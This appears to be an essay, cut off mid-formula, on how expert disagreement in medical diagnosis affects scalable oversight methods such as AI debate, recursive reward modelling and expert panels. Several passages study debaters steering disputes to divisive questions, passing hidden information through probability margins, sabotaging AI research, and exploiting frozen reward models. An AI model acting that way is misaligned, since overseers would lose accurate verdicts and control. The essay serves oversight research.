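# Expert disagreement and the assumptions of scalable oversight

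## Human judges in AI oversight, and the ways experts can disagree

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that aims to let people accurately supervise AI systems on work they could not check unaided. Developers train many AI systems by having people rate or compare answers, then pushing the system towards the answers rated highly. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once the system knows more than the raters do, they may reward answers that only look right, which trains the system to produce more of them.

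Several methods help the raters, for instance by having a second AI system point out faults in the first one's work. They all still end with a verdict from a judge, the person or model whose decision the method relies on. The early proposals mostly describe one human judge. If two competent judges would give opposite verdicts on the same answer, it is unclear what the system should learn.

Medicine already has cases like this. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, examines thin cores of a patient's prostate, decides whether they contain cancer, and grades any cancer from 1 to 5 by how aggressive it looks. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 150 slides of this tissue and had eleven pathologists read the same slides. Two specialists set the correct answers and discussed the slides they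 disagreed on. The system flagged all 109 slides with cancer, while the majority verdict of the eleven missed two. On the 41 benign slides, the system raised three false alarms and the majority raised two. Overall, the system made only one fewer error than the majority, and some of the researchers worked for its maker, but a majority of eleven is a higher standard than the single doctor most patients get.

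On grades, however, the system matched the specialists on only 57 of the 109 cancers, and it tended to grade higher than they did. If a developer wanted to train the next version on human verdicts, someone would have to decide whether to reward the system's answer on each of the other 52 slides. The system may be wrong, but the specialists may be too, since they worked without the antibody stains that some laboratories use in doubtful cases. Or two other equally good specialists might have agreed with the system.

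Experts still outperform AI in some areas of medicine. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. But oversight methods have to work in the areas where AI does outperform experts.

### Three ways to help the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained only to win. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali,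 and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport problem because the debate raised it. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honest argument wins. On a biopsy slide, two systems might narrow their dispute to whether one gland still has its outer layer of cells. This last question, called the leaf question, is the one the judge has to get right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests, as an intuition rather than a finding, that debate may correct a strong judge's mistakes but deepen a weak judge's biases.

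A reward model learns from human ratings to score another model's outputs. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested recursive reward modelling, which builds such models in stages, with each trained AI system helping people to evaluate the next. To judge a novel written by an AI system, a person would get help from earlier systems that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. "Is this cancer?" is one such question. They reply that the person can ask for an explanation and evaluate that. They also restrict themselves to one system serving one user, and leave aside how to combine the preferences of several users.

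Pathologists have begun to work with roughly this kind of help. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI assistance raised pathologists' balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnostic category equal weight, from 88.5% to 95.1%. The pathologists also agreed with each other more, but this is harder to interpret, because people who take the same advice will agree more whether or not the advice is good. *iSight* (2026) tested the reading of tissue stains. On images with a known answer, the AI system located the stain correctly 79% of the time and the pathologists 68%. The pathologists improved after seeing the system's suggestions but still did worse than the system alone. A developer who used their assisted verdicts as the reward would sometimes penalize the system for correct answers.

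An expert panel replaces the single judge with several. Its members can vote, discuss the case until they agree, or follow a structured procedure such as the Delphi technique, in which experts typically give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists all of these as possibilities to test if individual judges prove too weak. Medical researchers routinely use panels. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022), two specialists from a panel of six read each American biopsy, and a third was called in where the two differed.

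### Measuring agreement

A study of diagnostic accuracy needs a reference standard, the answer that the researchers treat as correct. It can come from following the patient over time, a further test, or an expert panel. Concordance is the share of readings that match the reference diagnosis. The AI system that Saraf and colleagues tested matched the reference grade in 57 of 109 readings, a concordance of 52%.

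When the reference labels are opinions, concordance measures agreement with the people who gave them. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* reports that six skin pathologists reviewed 73 growths, each either a cancer or a kind of wart, and split three against three on five of them. On four others, most of the panel saw a wart where the original label was cancer. Training on the original labels would reward a system for saying "cancer" in those four cases, but training on the panel's votes would not. Bulten and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that algorithms learn the grading habits of particular pathologists. Several teams in the competition they ran dealt with doubtful labels by using software to find cases where the pathologist's grade was far from the model's prediction, then dropping or relabelling those cases. This is sensible if the odd grades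 are mistakes, but if they come from a minority of pathologists with a different standard, it removes that minority's judgments from the training data.

Researchers also compare experts directly with each other. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

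Cohen's kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding.

| | Examiner 2: fit | Examiner 2: unfit | Total |
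|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: fit | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: unfit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The two examiners agreed on 52 + 1 = 53 dogs, or 88%. Multiplying their rates for each answer and adding the products gives the agreement expected by chance: (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60) = 0.858. It is this high because both examiners said "fit" for most of the dogs. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18, which counts as slight or poor on common rating scales.

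Kowalska and colleagues then kept the seven disagreements and changed the mix of dogs, so that both examiners said "fit" for 27 and "unfit" for 26. Raw agreement is still 88%, but chance agreement falls to about 50%, so kappa rises to 0.77. If, in the original table, both examiners had passed the one dog they both failed, kappa would drop to −0.03, still with 53 agreements.

So a low kappa for a rare condition does not show that the examiners were careless, and kappas from studies with different shares of sick patients are hard to compare. But the 0.18 does reflect real disagreement. Eight of the dogs received a fail from at least one examiner, and the examiners agreed on only one of those eight. For anyone who relies on judges to catch rare, serious faults in an AI system's work, agreement on those eight cases matters more than the 88% agreement overall.

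Medical studies often use two extensions of kappa. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters. Weighted kappa is for ordered grades and counts a disagreement between grades 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

### Why experts differ

Experts disagree often enough that their disagreements need to be sorted by kind. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, for example, eight expert pathologists all gave the same diagnosis for only 424 of 792 suspected melanomas. A figure like that combines several kinds of disagreement that call for different remedies.

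Some expert disagreement comes from slips, as when a tired reader overlooks a small patch of tumour or clicks the wrong box. Occasion noise, the variation in one expert's answers to the same case at different times, is similar. Bulten and colleagues describe considerable variation in prostate grading, both within and between pathologists. If slips are independent, other readers will usually outvote them. Slips are therefore unlikely to explain the two cancers that most of the eleven pathologists missed in the study by Saraf and colleagues. Something about those slides probably misled several readers in the same way.

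Experts also differ in skill. *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading* compares four pathologists who graded 425 biopsies. The two specialists agreed with the consensus of the four at weighted kappas of 0.90 and 0.91, and the two generalists at 0.71 and 0.65. The generalists may have shared a way of grading, since they agreed with each other at 0.69 but with the specialists at only 0.50 to 0.59. If they were merely noisier, they should have agreed better with the steadier specialists than with each other. With two people in each group, this is only a hint. Experts who apply the same criteria, or the same threshold for action, form what can be called a school, and its members can make the same mistakes.

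Missing information is often the easiest source of disagreement to remove. Spitz tumours are skin growths, mostly harmless, that can look very like melanoma. In *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors*, Lucassen, Romers and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced pathologists one slide per case with basic details about the patient, but withheld the special stains and genetic results. The AI models did better than the pathologists at telling Spitz tumours from melanoma, though most of the differences between the models and individual pathologists were not statistically significant. Outside the study, a pathologist in doubt can order the tests, and the results can usually settle a disagreement over the slide. Lucassen and colleagues assume that a stain costs about €100 and takes a day, and that molecular analysis costs €1,000 and takes ten days.

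Lucassen and colleagues also had to sort the Spitz tumours into benign, intermediate and malignant, and no test settles that. Pathologists classified them using the stains and genetic findings, but 54 of the 393 tumours still had a label that straddled two categories, such as "benign/intermediate". The researchers put these in the more severe category for training. Those 54 labels reflect vague boundaries between the categories, not mistakes by the pathologists. Kidney cancer grading has the same problem. *Artificial intelligence empowers full-stack histopathological diagnosis and prognosis of renal cell tumor* notes that it remains uncertain how prominent one structure in the cell nucleus must be to justify a higher grade, and cites a kappa of 0.45 between two pathologists.

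When the boundary between two categories is vague, developers sometimes choose where to draw it. Saraf and colleagues labelled two kinds of suspicious but not clearly cancerous tissue as low-grade cancer when they trained their system, because they preferred false alarms to missed tumours. That choice depends mostly on which mistake is worse, rather than on what the tissue is, and doctors can disagree about that as well.

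### One risk, two decisions

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the standard account of treatment decisions to Pauker and Kassirer, who in 1975 described the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat for malaria when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but who wants to be nearly certain that a suspicious lump in the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

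The threshold follows from a rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for classifiers in general: choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a biopsy is borderline and the doctor must decide whether to recommend an operation. Let p be the probability of cancer, C_fp the cost of a false alarm (an operation nobody needed) and C_fn the cost of a miss (a cancer left in place). Correct decisions cost nothing. Operating then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Operating is the better choice when

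p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Now take two doctors who have read the same slide, seen the same test results and agreed that the risk of cancer is 20%.

| | False alarm | Miss | Threshold | Expected cost of operating | Expected cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.8 | Operate |
| Second doctor | 3 | 7 | 30% | 2.4 | 1.4 | Wait |

The two doctors share every fact and still act differently, so a better microscope or a second look would not settle their disagreement. If an AI system recommended the operation, the first doctor would reward it and the second would penalize it, and both would have judged it correctly by their own standards. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original threshold model did not explicitly include the values of the person deciding, which are the only source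 of disagreement in this example.

A disagreement is resolvable if it ends when someone corrects a slip or supplies missing information. It is principled if competent, informed and reflective experts still disagree because they use different criteria, hold different prior beliefs or weigh harms differently. The two doctors' disagreement is purely principled. Real disagreements are usually a mix of the two kinds, and an outsider who sees only two different answers cannot tell which kind they are seeing.

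Weights like these can decide whether an AI system counts as better than a doctor. On American biopsies, the representative algorithm that Bulten and colleagues tested caught 96.4% of cancers and correctly cleared 75.0% of benign samples. The representative pathologist caught 91.9% and cleared 95.0%. In a set of 100 cancers and 100 benign samples, the algorithm would miss 3.6 cancers and raise 25 false alarms, while the pathologist would miss 8.1 and raise 5. With the first doctor's weights, the algorithm's errors add up to 57.4 and the pathologist's to 77.9, so the algorithm is the better reader. With the second doctor's weights, the totals are 100.2 and 71.7, so the pathologist is better. A different mix of patients would change these totals. Developers can also adjust how readily an algorithm calls cancer, but someone still has to choose that setting.

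*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* anticipates that people will still disagree about which actions are good even after ideal reflection. It suggests that an AI system that recognises such a dispute should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or hold back and let people deliberate further. That may be enough for many decisions, but it does not help much with the borderline biopsy, because the second doctor recommends holding back and the first thinks that is a mistake.

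How much this disagreement damages scalable oversight depends on how much agreement the methods require from their judges. If a method needs every qualified judge to reach the same verdict, principled disagreement breaks it. But some methods may need less. The judges in a debate may only have to agree on the leaf question, such as the state of one gland, and can differ about the operation. A reward model may be able to learn from divided raters as long as each rater is consistent and each judgment is labelled with the rater who gave it. For debate, recursive reward modelling and panels, the question to test is whether the judges have to agree or whether something weaker is enough.

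## What the theory of debate requires of its judges

The original mathematical case for debate assumes a single judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. Later versions loosen this assumption and differ in how much disagreement they allow.

### One judge who never wavers

Irving and colleagues define a game with a fixed limit on the number of statements, in which the two debaters, Alice and Bob, may give the same answer. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount. They treat it as an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the answer could vary by setting. Their mathematics covers a simpler case, in which both debaters play perfectly.

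For this case they replace the judge with a function H: Q → {0,1}, which takes a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the statement's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

On its own, H can only answer questions that are easy to compute. If Alice may add a statement x, the answer to a question q is yes when some x convinces the judge:

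∃x H(q, x) = 1

This covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. If Bob may reply with a statement y, the answer is yes when Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

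Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. Alice has to say how many lie in each half, and answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob points to the second. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob points to 9 to 12. Alice claims one in 9 to 10 and one in 11 to 12. Bob points to 9 to 10, and Alice has to say which of those two numbers is prime. If she picks 9, the judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. Each step halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 steps.

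The proof of the general result is short. For any problem in PSPACE, a textbook theorem supplies a function H and a number of statements n such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

This formula also describes a debate that Alice can win whatever Bob does, so a debate judged by H solves the problem.

The judge, H, appears only at the end of the formula, but every earlier move depends on it, because perfect debaters choose each statement by looking ahead to what H would return. The proof also begins by choosing an H that fits the problem, which a developer who recruits doctors as judges can't do.

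The two doctors agreed that a patient had a 20% risk of cancer but disagreed about operating. If the best arguments on both sides leave open only whether a 20% risk justifies the operation, the first doctor is a function H₁ that returns yes, and the second is a function H₂ that returns no. Perfect debaters would argue for the operation in front of the first doctor and for waiting in front of the second. The theorem holds for each doctor separately and gives no reason to prefer either one.

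A developer might instead draw a judge at random for each debate. If 60% of the pool would operate, the case for operating wins 60% of the time. Debaters trained to win would therefore both learn to recommend the operation every time. The trained system would then give the majority's answer without showing that 40% of the judges reject it.

Random judges also change how a losing debater behaves. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because a riskier game offers some chance of winning. A question that divides the judges gives a losing debater a similar chance. If Bob is sure to lose on the facts, moving the dispute to a point where 40% of judges would side with Bob raises Bob's chance of winning from zero to 40%. So debates might end on divisive questions more often than one would expect from the original subject. Irving and colleagues suggest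 that judges could give scores instead of naming a winner, which would penalize risky moves that make the expected score worse.

They discuss unreliable judges mainly in terms of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their remedies include taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges and giving better judges more weight. They suggest identifying better judges with independent tests or by comparing each judge with a stronger signal, such as the majority vote. The comparison would work if judges differ only in skill, but if a minority belong to a different school of thought, it would give them less weight for holding a different standard.

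### How many judges a vote needs

A panel for every debate sounds expensive, but debate needs very little judging. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which performs one elementary logical step. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts the result or points to a gate that Alice got wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads the location that Bob gives, which takes log₂(s) bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs:

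number of queries ≤ log₂(s) + 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. By their formula, a judge would need at most about 43 for a computation with a trillion gates. They also prove that a debate can settle a problem with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, a class slightly larger than PSPACE.

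Most of these queries only read an address, which a computer can do. Only one small check requires judgment, and the judge in the paper is a deterministic machine that never gets it wrong. The paper lists the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem. If that one check is a matter of opinion, the outcome of the whole debate depends on who makes it. However, a developer who needs only one judgment per debate can afford to ask many people for it.

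How many people depends on how divided they are. Suppose a share p of a large population of judges favours one answer, with p above one half, and a developer draws n judges independently. For the majority of the sample to match the majority of the population 95% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives

n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

With a 60/40 split, this is 2.71 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 65 judges. The approximation is rough for larger majorities, so the first three rows below use exact binomial probabilities.

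| Split in the population | Chance that three judges match the majority | Judges needed to match it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 97% | 3 |
| 80/20 | 90% | 7 |
| 70/30 | 78% | about 15 |
| 60/40 | 65% | about 65 |
| 51/49 | 51% | about 6,800 |

A panel of three is therefore good at catching an occasional mistake on a question where nearly everyone would give the same answer after a second look, but it is a poor way to find out what members of a divided profession think.

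The developer doesn't need all 65 judges for each debate in training. If many debates depend on similar questions, single verdicts from different judges average out, and the system learns the majority's answer. The larger panel matters when the developer has to rely on the verdict from a single debate, for instance in a test set or a high-stakes decision.

The majority of the population may still be wrong. If 60% of pathologists misread a certain kind of slide, one randomly chosen pathologist gets it right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 65 gets it right only about 5% of the time, so adding judges makes the verdict worse. The verdict can also depend on which population the judges are drawn from. If generalists and specialists grade prostate cancer differently, a vote of all practising pathologists might settle on a different grade from a vote of specialists.

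### Judges who answer at random

Irving and colleagues knew that randomness was a problem for their protocol. If each step of a process involves some chance, a dishonest Alice can pick outcomes that look plausible one at a time but are extremely unlikely together. They left open how to design a natural protocol for this case.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, solved a version of this problem. Their judge is a stochastic oracle O, which answers each question yes or no with some probability. This can represent a pool of people who disagree. If three quarters would say yes to a question, O answers yes with probability 0.75.

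The debaters argue about the result of a plan M, a set of instructions that calls on human judgment at some of its steps. The plan has to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how much its result can change when the human answers change. Let O′ be any other oracle. Then, for every input,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (the largest gap between O and O′ on any question)

A plan that picks one study at random and returns a rater's opinion of it has a K of about 1, because its result shifts by no more than the raters' opinions do. A plan that returns yes only if ten separate judgments are all yes has a K of up to 10. If each judgment's chance of a yes falls from 100% to 95%, the chance that all ten are yes falls from 100% to about 60%. In general, K grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, T.

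Under the theorem, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least three fifths of the time, and a dishonest Alice defending a false claim wins at most two fifths of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The number of human answers needed grows with K² and does not depend on T. The computation an honest debater needs grows only in proportion to K² × T log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

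At each step, Alice states the probability of the next result. Where the step calls for a human opinion, this is the probability that a person would say yes. Alice and Bob then each supply part of a random number that determines the result, so neither can choose it. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers. Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability. The verifier then collects human answers to that one question and compares the share who said yes with Alice's probability.

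The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and Alice leaves one out, estimating a three-quarters chance that a person would call it flawed. Bob objects, and the question goes to a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The raters don't have to agree, but Alice has to predict how far they disagree, and she would lose by claiming that everyone sees the flaw.

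With K = 1, the proof requires Alice's estimate to be within 1/600 of the measured share, and the verifier collects about 20 million answers to check it. These constants are for proving how the verifier's workload grows, and a working system would presumably accept a looser match. Checking an estimate of 75% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 290 raters.

The theorem also requires the plan's final answer to be yes more than two thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and less than a third of the time when it is no. Individual steps can divide the raters evenly, but the theorem does not cover a plan whose result comes out 60/40. Polling 65 people within the plan and using their majority would turn 60/40 into 95/5. But this makes the result more sensitive to small changes in opinion near an even split, which raises K to about 6.5 and multiplies the number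 of human answers by roughly 40.

The oracle's lack of memory is a harder problem for medical judges. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), describing the same protocol, states that the oracle's answers are independent even when a question is repeated. This describes a pool in which a new person answers each time, but not a single pathologist, who may give the same answer every time and whose answers to different questions are connected.

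Suppose a plan recommends surgery if a tumour counts as high-grade and if a high-grade tumour justifies surgery at the patient's age. Half the judges define "high-grade" broadly but would not operate on someone this old. The other half would operate at any age but define "high-grade" too narrowly to include this tumour. No judge would operate. Yet if a different random judge answers each question, both answers are yes a quarter of the time, so the plan recommends surgery in a quarter of cases. The protocol would carry out this plan correctly, because the error comes from treating two schools of judges as one random judge.

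Tolerance for variation also gives the debaters some freedom. Alice's probabilities only have to be accurate to within a margin, and Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this margin to pass on information unrelated to the question and still win. The amount in each round may be small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A wider margin would require fewer raters but let debaters pass on more of this information.

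### Arguments that survive small errors

In the debate about primes, Bob could always find the half that contained the lie, but in some debates Bob can't. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Alice splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so they know that one of the claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor x, which is too hard for either of them. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument.

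*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim where Bob's probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns more the larger the error turns out to be. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob can spread some doubt over all the claims, and Alice can't reliably find a probability to attack.

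This also means that an honest Alice may lose if slight doubts about each claim add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for ρ-stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. In the paper's example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. The definition covers errors that happen together as well as independent ones. The paper's earlier definition of stability broke the main theorem, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the one given here.

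Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require stability when human judgments are fuzzy, since an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims deserves suspicion. An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because Alice loses with it whether it is true or false. But the judge at the end of the debate is again a fixed function that returns 0 or 1, and the same bound soon stops being informative if we apply it to divided judges. With ρ = 4 and a 5% chance of error in each claim, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. If 40% of judges would reject each claim, the limit is 160%, which rules nothing out.

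*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks the claim into parts and gives an answer for each. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case Alice loses, or picks one part at random to debate further, with higher odds for the parts that matter more. If Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion when most of them don't, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the supposedly supporting papers, so a random pick among those finds a false description at least 25% of the time. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support it, one mistake would overturn the conclusion, and Bob can object that the whole argument is too sensitive.

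Over d rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything would take 99³ (about 970,000) judgments. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not look inside. They say all earlier theoretical work on debate does this.

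The same arithmetic applies to expert opinion. If a share s of pathologists would call a slide cancer, the claim that most of them would has a sensitivity of s / (s − ½). This is 4 when two thirds of them would, 6 at 60%, and 51 at 51%. A debate with a limit of 10 would accept the claim in the first two cases and reject it in the third as too close to call. The judge would then have to settle what a particular pathologist said about the slide, which nobody disputes. The debate would establish what most pathologists think, but not whether they are right.

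### When the judges are wrong

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that formal analyses of debate let human judgments define what is correct. In the caffeine example, a study has a three-quarters chance of counting as flawed because three quarters of people would call it flawed, so the raters can't be mistaken about it.

Their own model has one AI system and a person who checks its claim step by step and may make mistakes. The model limits the chance of accepting a false claim, provided someone can specify how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. More checks catch more false claims, but they also add chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the AI system answers properly and the person checks correctly 98% of the time in each round, 20 rounds guarantee a true claim only a 67% chance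 of acceptance. The model applies only to statements that are definitely true or false, so it allows for error but not for principled disagreement.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges face. This input can be an average of several judges or a sample from them, and a model that imitates the judges decides who wins. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry about systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time. Developers can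 compare judges with known answers in mathematics, but elsewhere they can only check that the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. Buhl and colleagues leave open how much systematic error is acceptable, and how many judges a developer needs and of what type. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

They also restrict the system to questions that do not involve value judgments. This excludes the two doctors' dispute about operating, but not disagreements about criteria. One of their sample tasks is to decide which rule would be "appropriate" for storing context in a piece of software, and competent engineers could disagree about that. If 40% of them hold a different standard from the rest, the training process will treat their verdicts as random error and average them out too.

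The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers wrote the safety case, has also sketched a way to cope with systematic errors. The sketch models the judges as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For a question that splits the judges 60/40, H returns 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. The sketch assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

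The protocol covers the worst case by letting Bob choose the judges' errors. Bob picks a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judges, he may replace their answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. In practice, the developer would use a saved copy of Bob as the rule. They would ask the copy whether to mark each question, reset it every time so that its choices stay consistent, and test it on random questions to make sure that it doesn't mark too many.

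This standard is demanding. The questions that matter to one debate may be a tiny fraction of the questions in μ. Bob could then overwrite every answer Alice needs while staying well within the limit, and Alice would lose even though her argument was sound.

The choice of μ is also a problem. It could be the natural distribution of questions that people usually get, or the distribution that trained debaters produce by steering towards certain questions. Suppose the judges are wrong about 100 of 10,000 everyday questions, or 1%. If skilled debaters steer half of all debates to those 100, the judges will be wrong in half of the debates. The developer can record which questions the debaters steer towards, but can only measure the judges' errors on them if someone knows the right answers.

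Principled disagreement does not fit the assumption well, because an answer can be wrong only if there is a right one. A cautious developer could count every question that divides the judges as a possible error, so that Alice would need an argument that holds on either view. But judges can be divided on a large share of the questions. The eight pathologists who read 792 suspected melanomas disagreed on 368 of them (46%), and few arguments would hold if Bob could overwrite that many answers.

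### Disagreement that outlasts reflection

This matters mainly because disagreement may persist however hard people think. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell expect that individuals and cultures would still disagree at reflective equilibrium, meaning in the answers they would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help avoiding their biases. Irving and Askell mostly discuss aligning an AI system with one person because that is already hard, but they say that aligning one with a group matters too.

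Their fallback is to make a choice that is reasonable on either view, or else to do nothing and deliberate further. They admit that this doesn't always work. A driver whose brakes have failed, for example, has to swerve left or right at once. But they think a safe form of inaction usually exists for long-term risks, because doing nothing leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system. This is a good argument for delaying a possibly catastrophic decision, but it is weaker for the borderline biopsy, where a cancer may grow while the doctors deliberate.

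The fallback also depends on the AI system recognising that people disagree. A debate that ends with one judge naming a winner gives the system little reason to learn this, unless the judge also rewards a debater for showing that the question can't be settled. The protocol with random judges gives it more reason to, because Alice has to predict how the raters will split.

Debate therefore allows judges to disagree about the original question and, in the 2023 protocol, about the leaf question too. But the debaters must be able to predict the answers of the pool of judges, and small changes in those answers must not overturn the conclusion. Debate also assumes that the system should learn the pool's answer. A developer who recruited every judge from one school of thought could meet all the mathematical conditions, and the system would learn that school's answers as correct.

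## What reward models and panel votes make of divided judges

A debate produces one verdict at a time, whereas recursive reward modelling turns many verdicts into a score and relies on that score at every later stage. If the judges are divided, the method used to combine their verdicts affects everything trained afterwards.

### One user and a chain of assistants

Leike and colleagues start from a simple loop. A user gives feedback on an AI system's behavior, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts. A reward model learns to predict this feedback, and the system learns by trial and error to score well on the reward model. The user keeps giving feedback as the system trains, because early experiments showed that systems learn to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning.

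The recursive version repeats the loop. The user first trains a system A₁ on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. In pathology, A₁ might count dividing cells, A₂ might grade tumours while the user checks the grades against those counts, and A₃ might recommend a treatment. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the checking and relies on the earlier systems for the rest.

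Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it and that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They leave open whether errors accumulate. A small mistake by A₁ could lead the user to reward a larger one by A₂. They suggest that groups of systems, or systems trained to look for mistakes, might keep errors small. If so, one could argue for the safety of the whole chain step by step, as in a proof by induction.

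Leike and colleagues restrict the proposal to a single user and claim that, given enough feedback, it works whatever that user prefers. That is plausible for one person, but when a group is divided, more feedback only measures the division more precisely, and it is unclear whose intentions the reward model should learn.

### What happens to a 60/40 split

Reward models usually learn from choices between two answers, with the help of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

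P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

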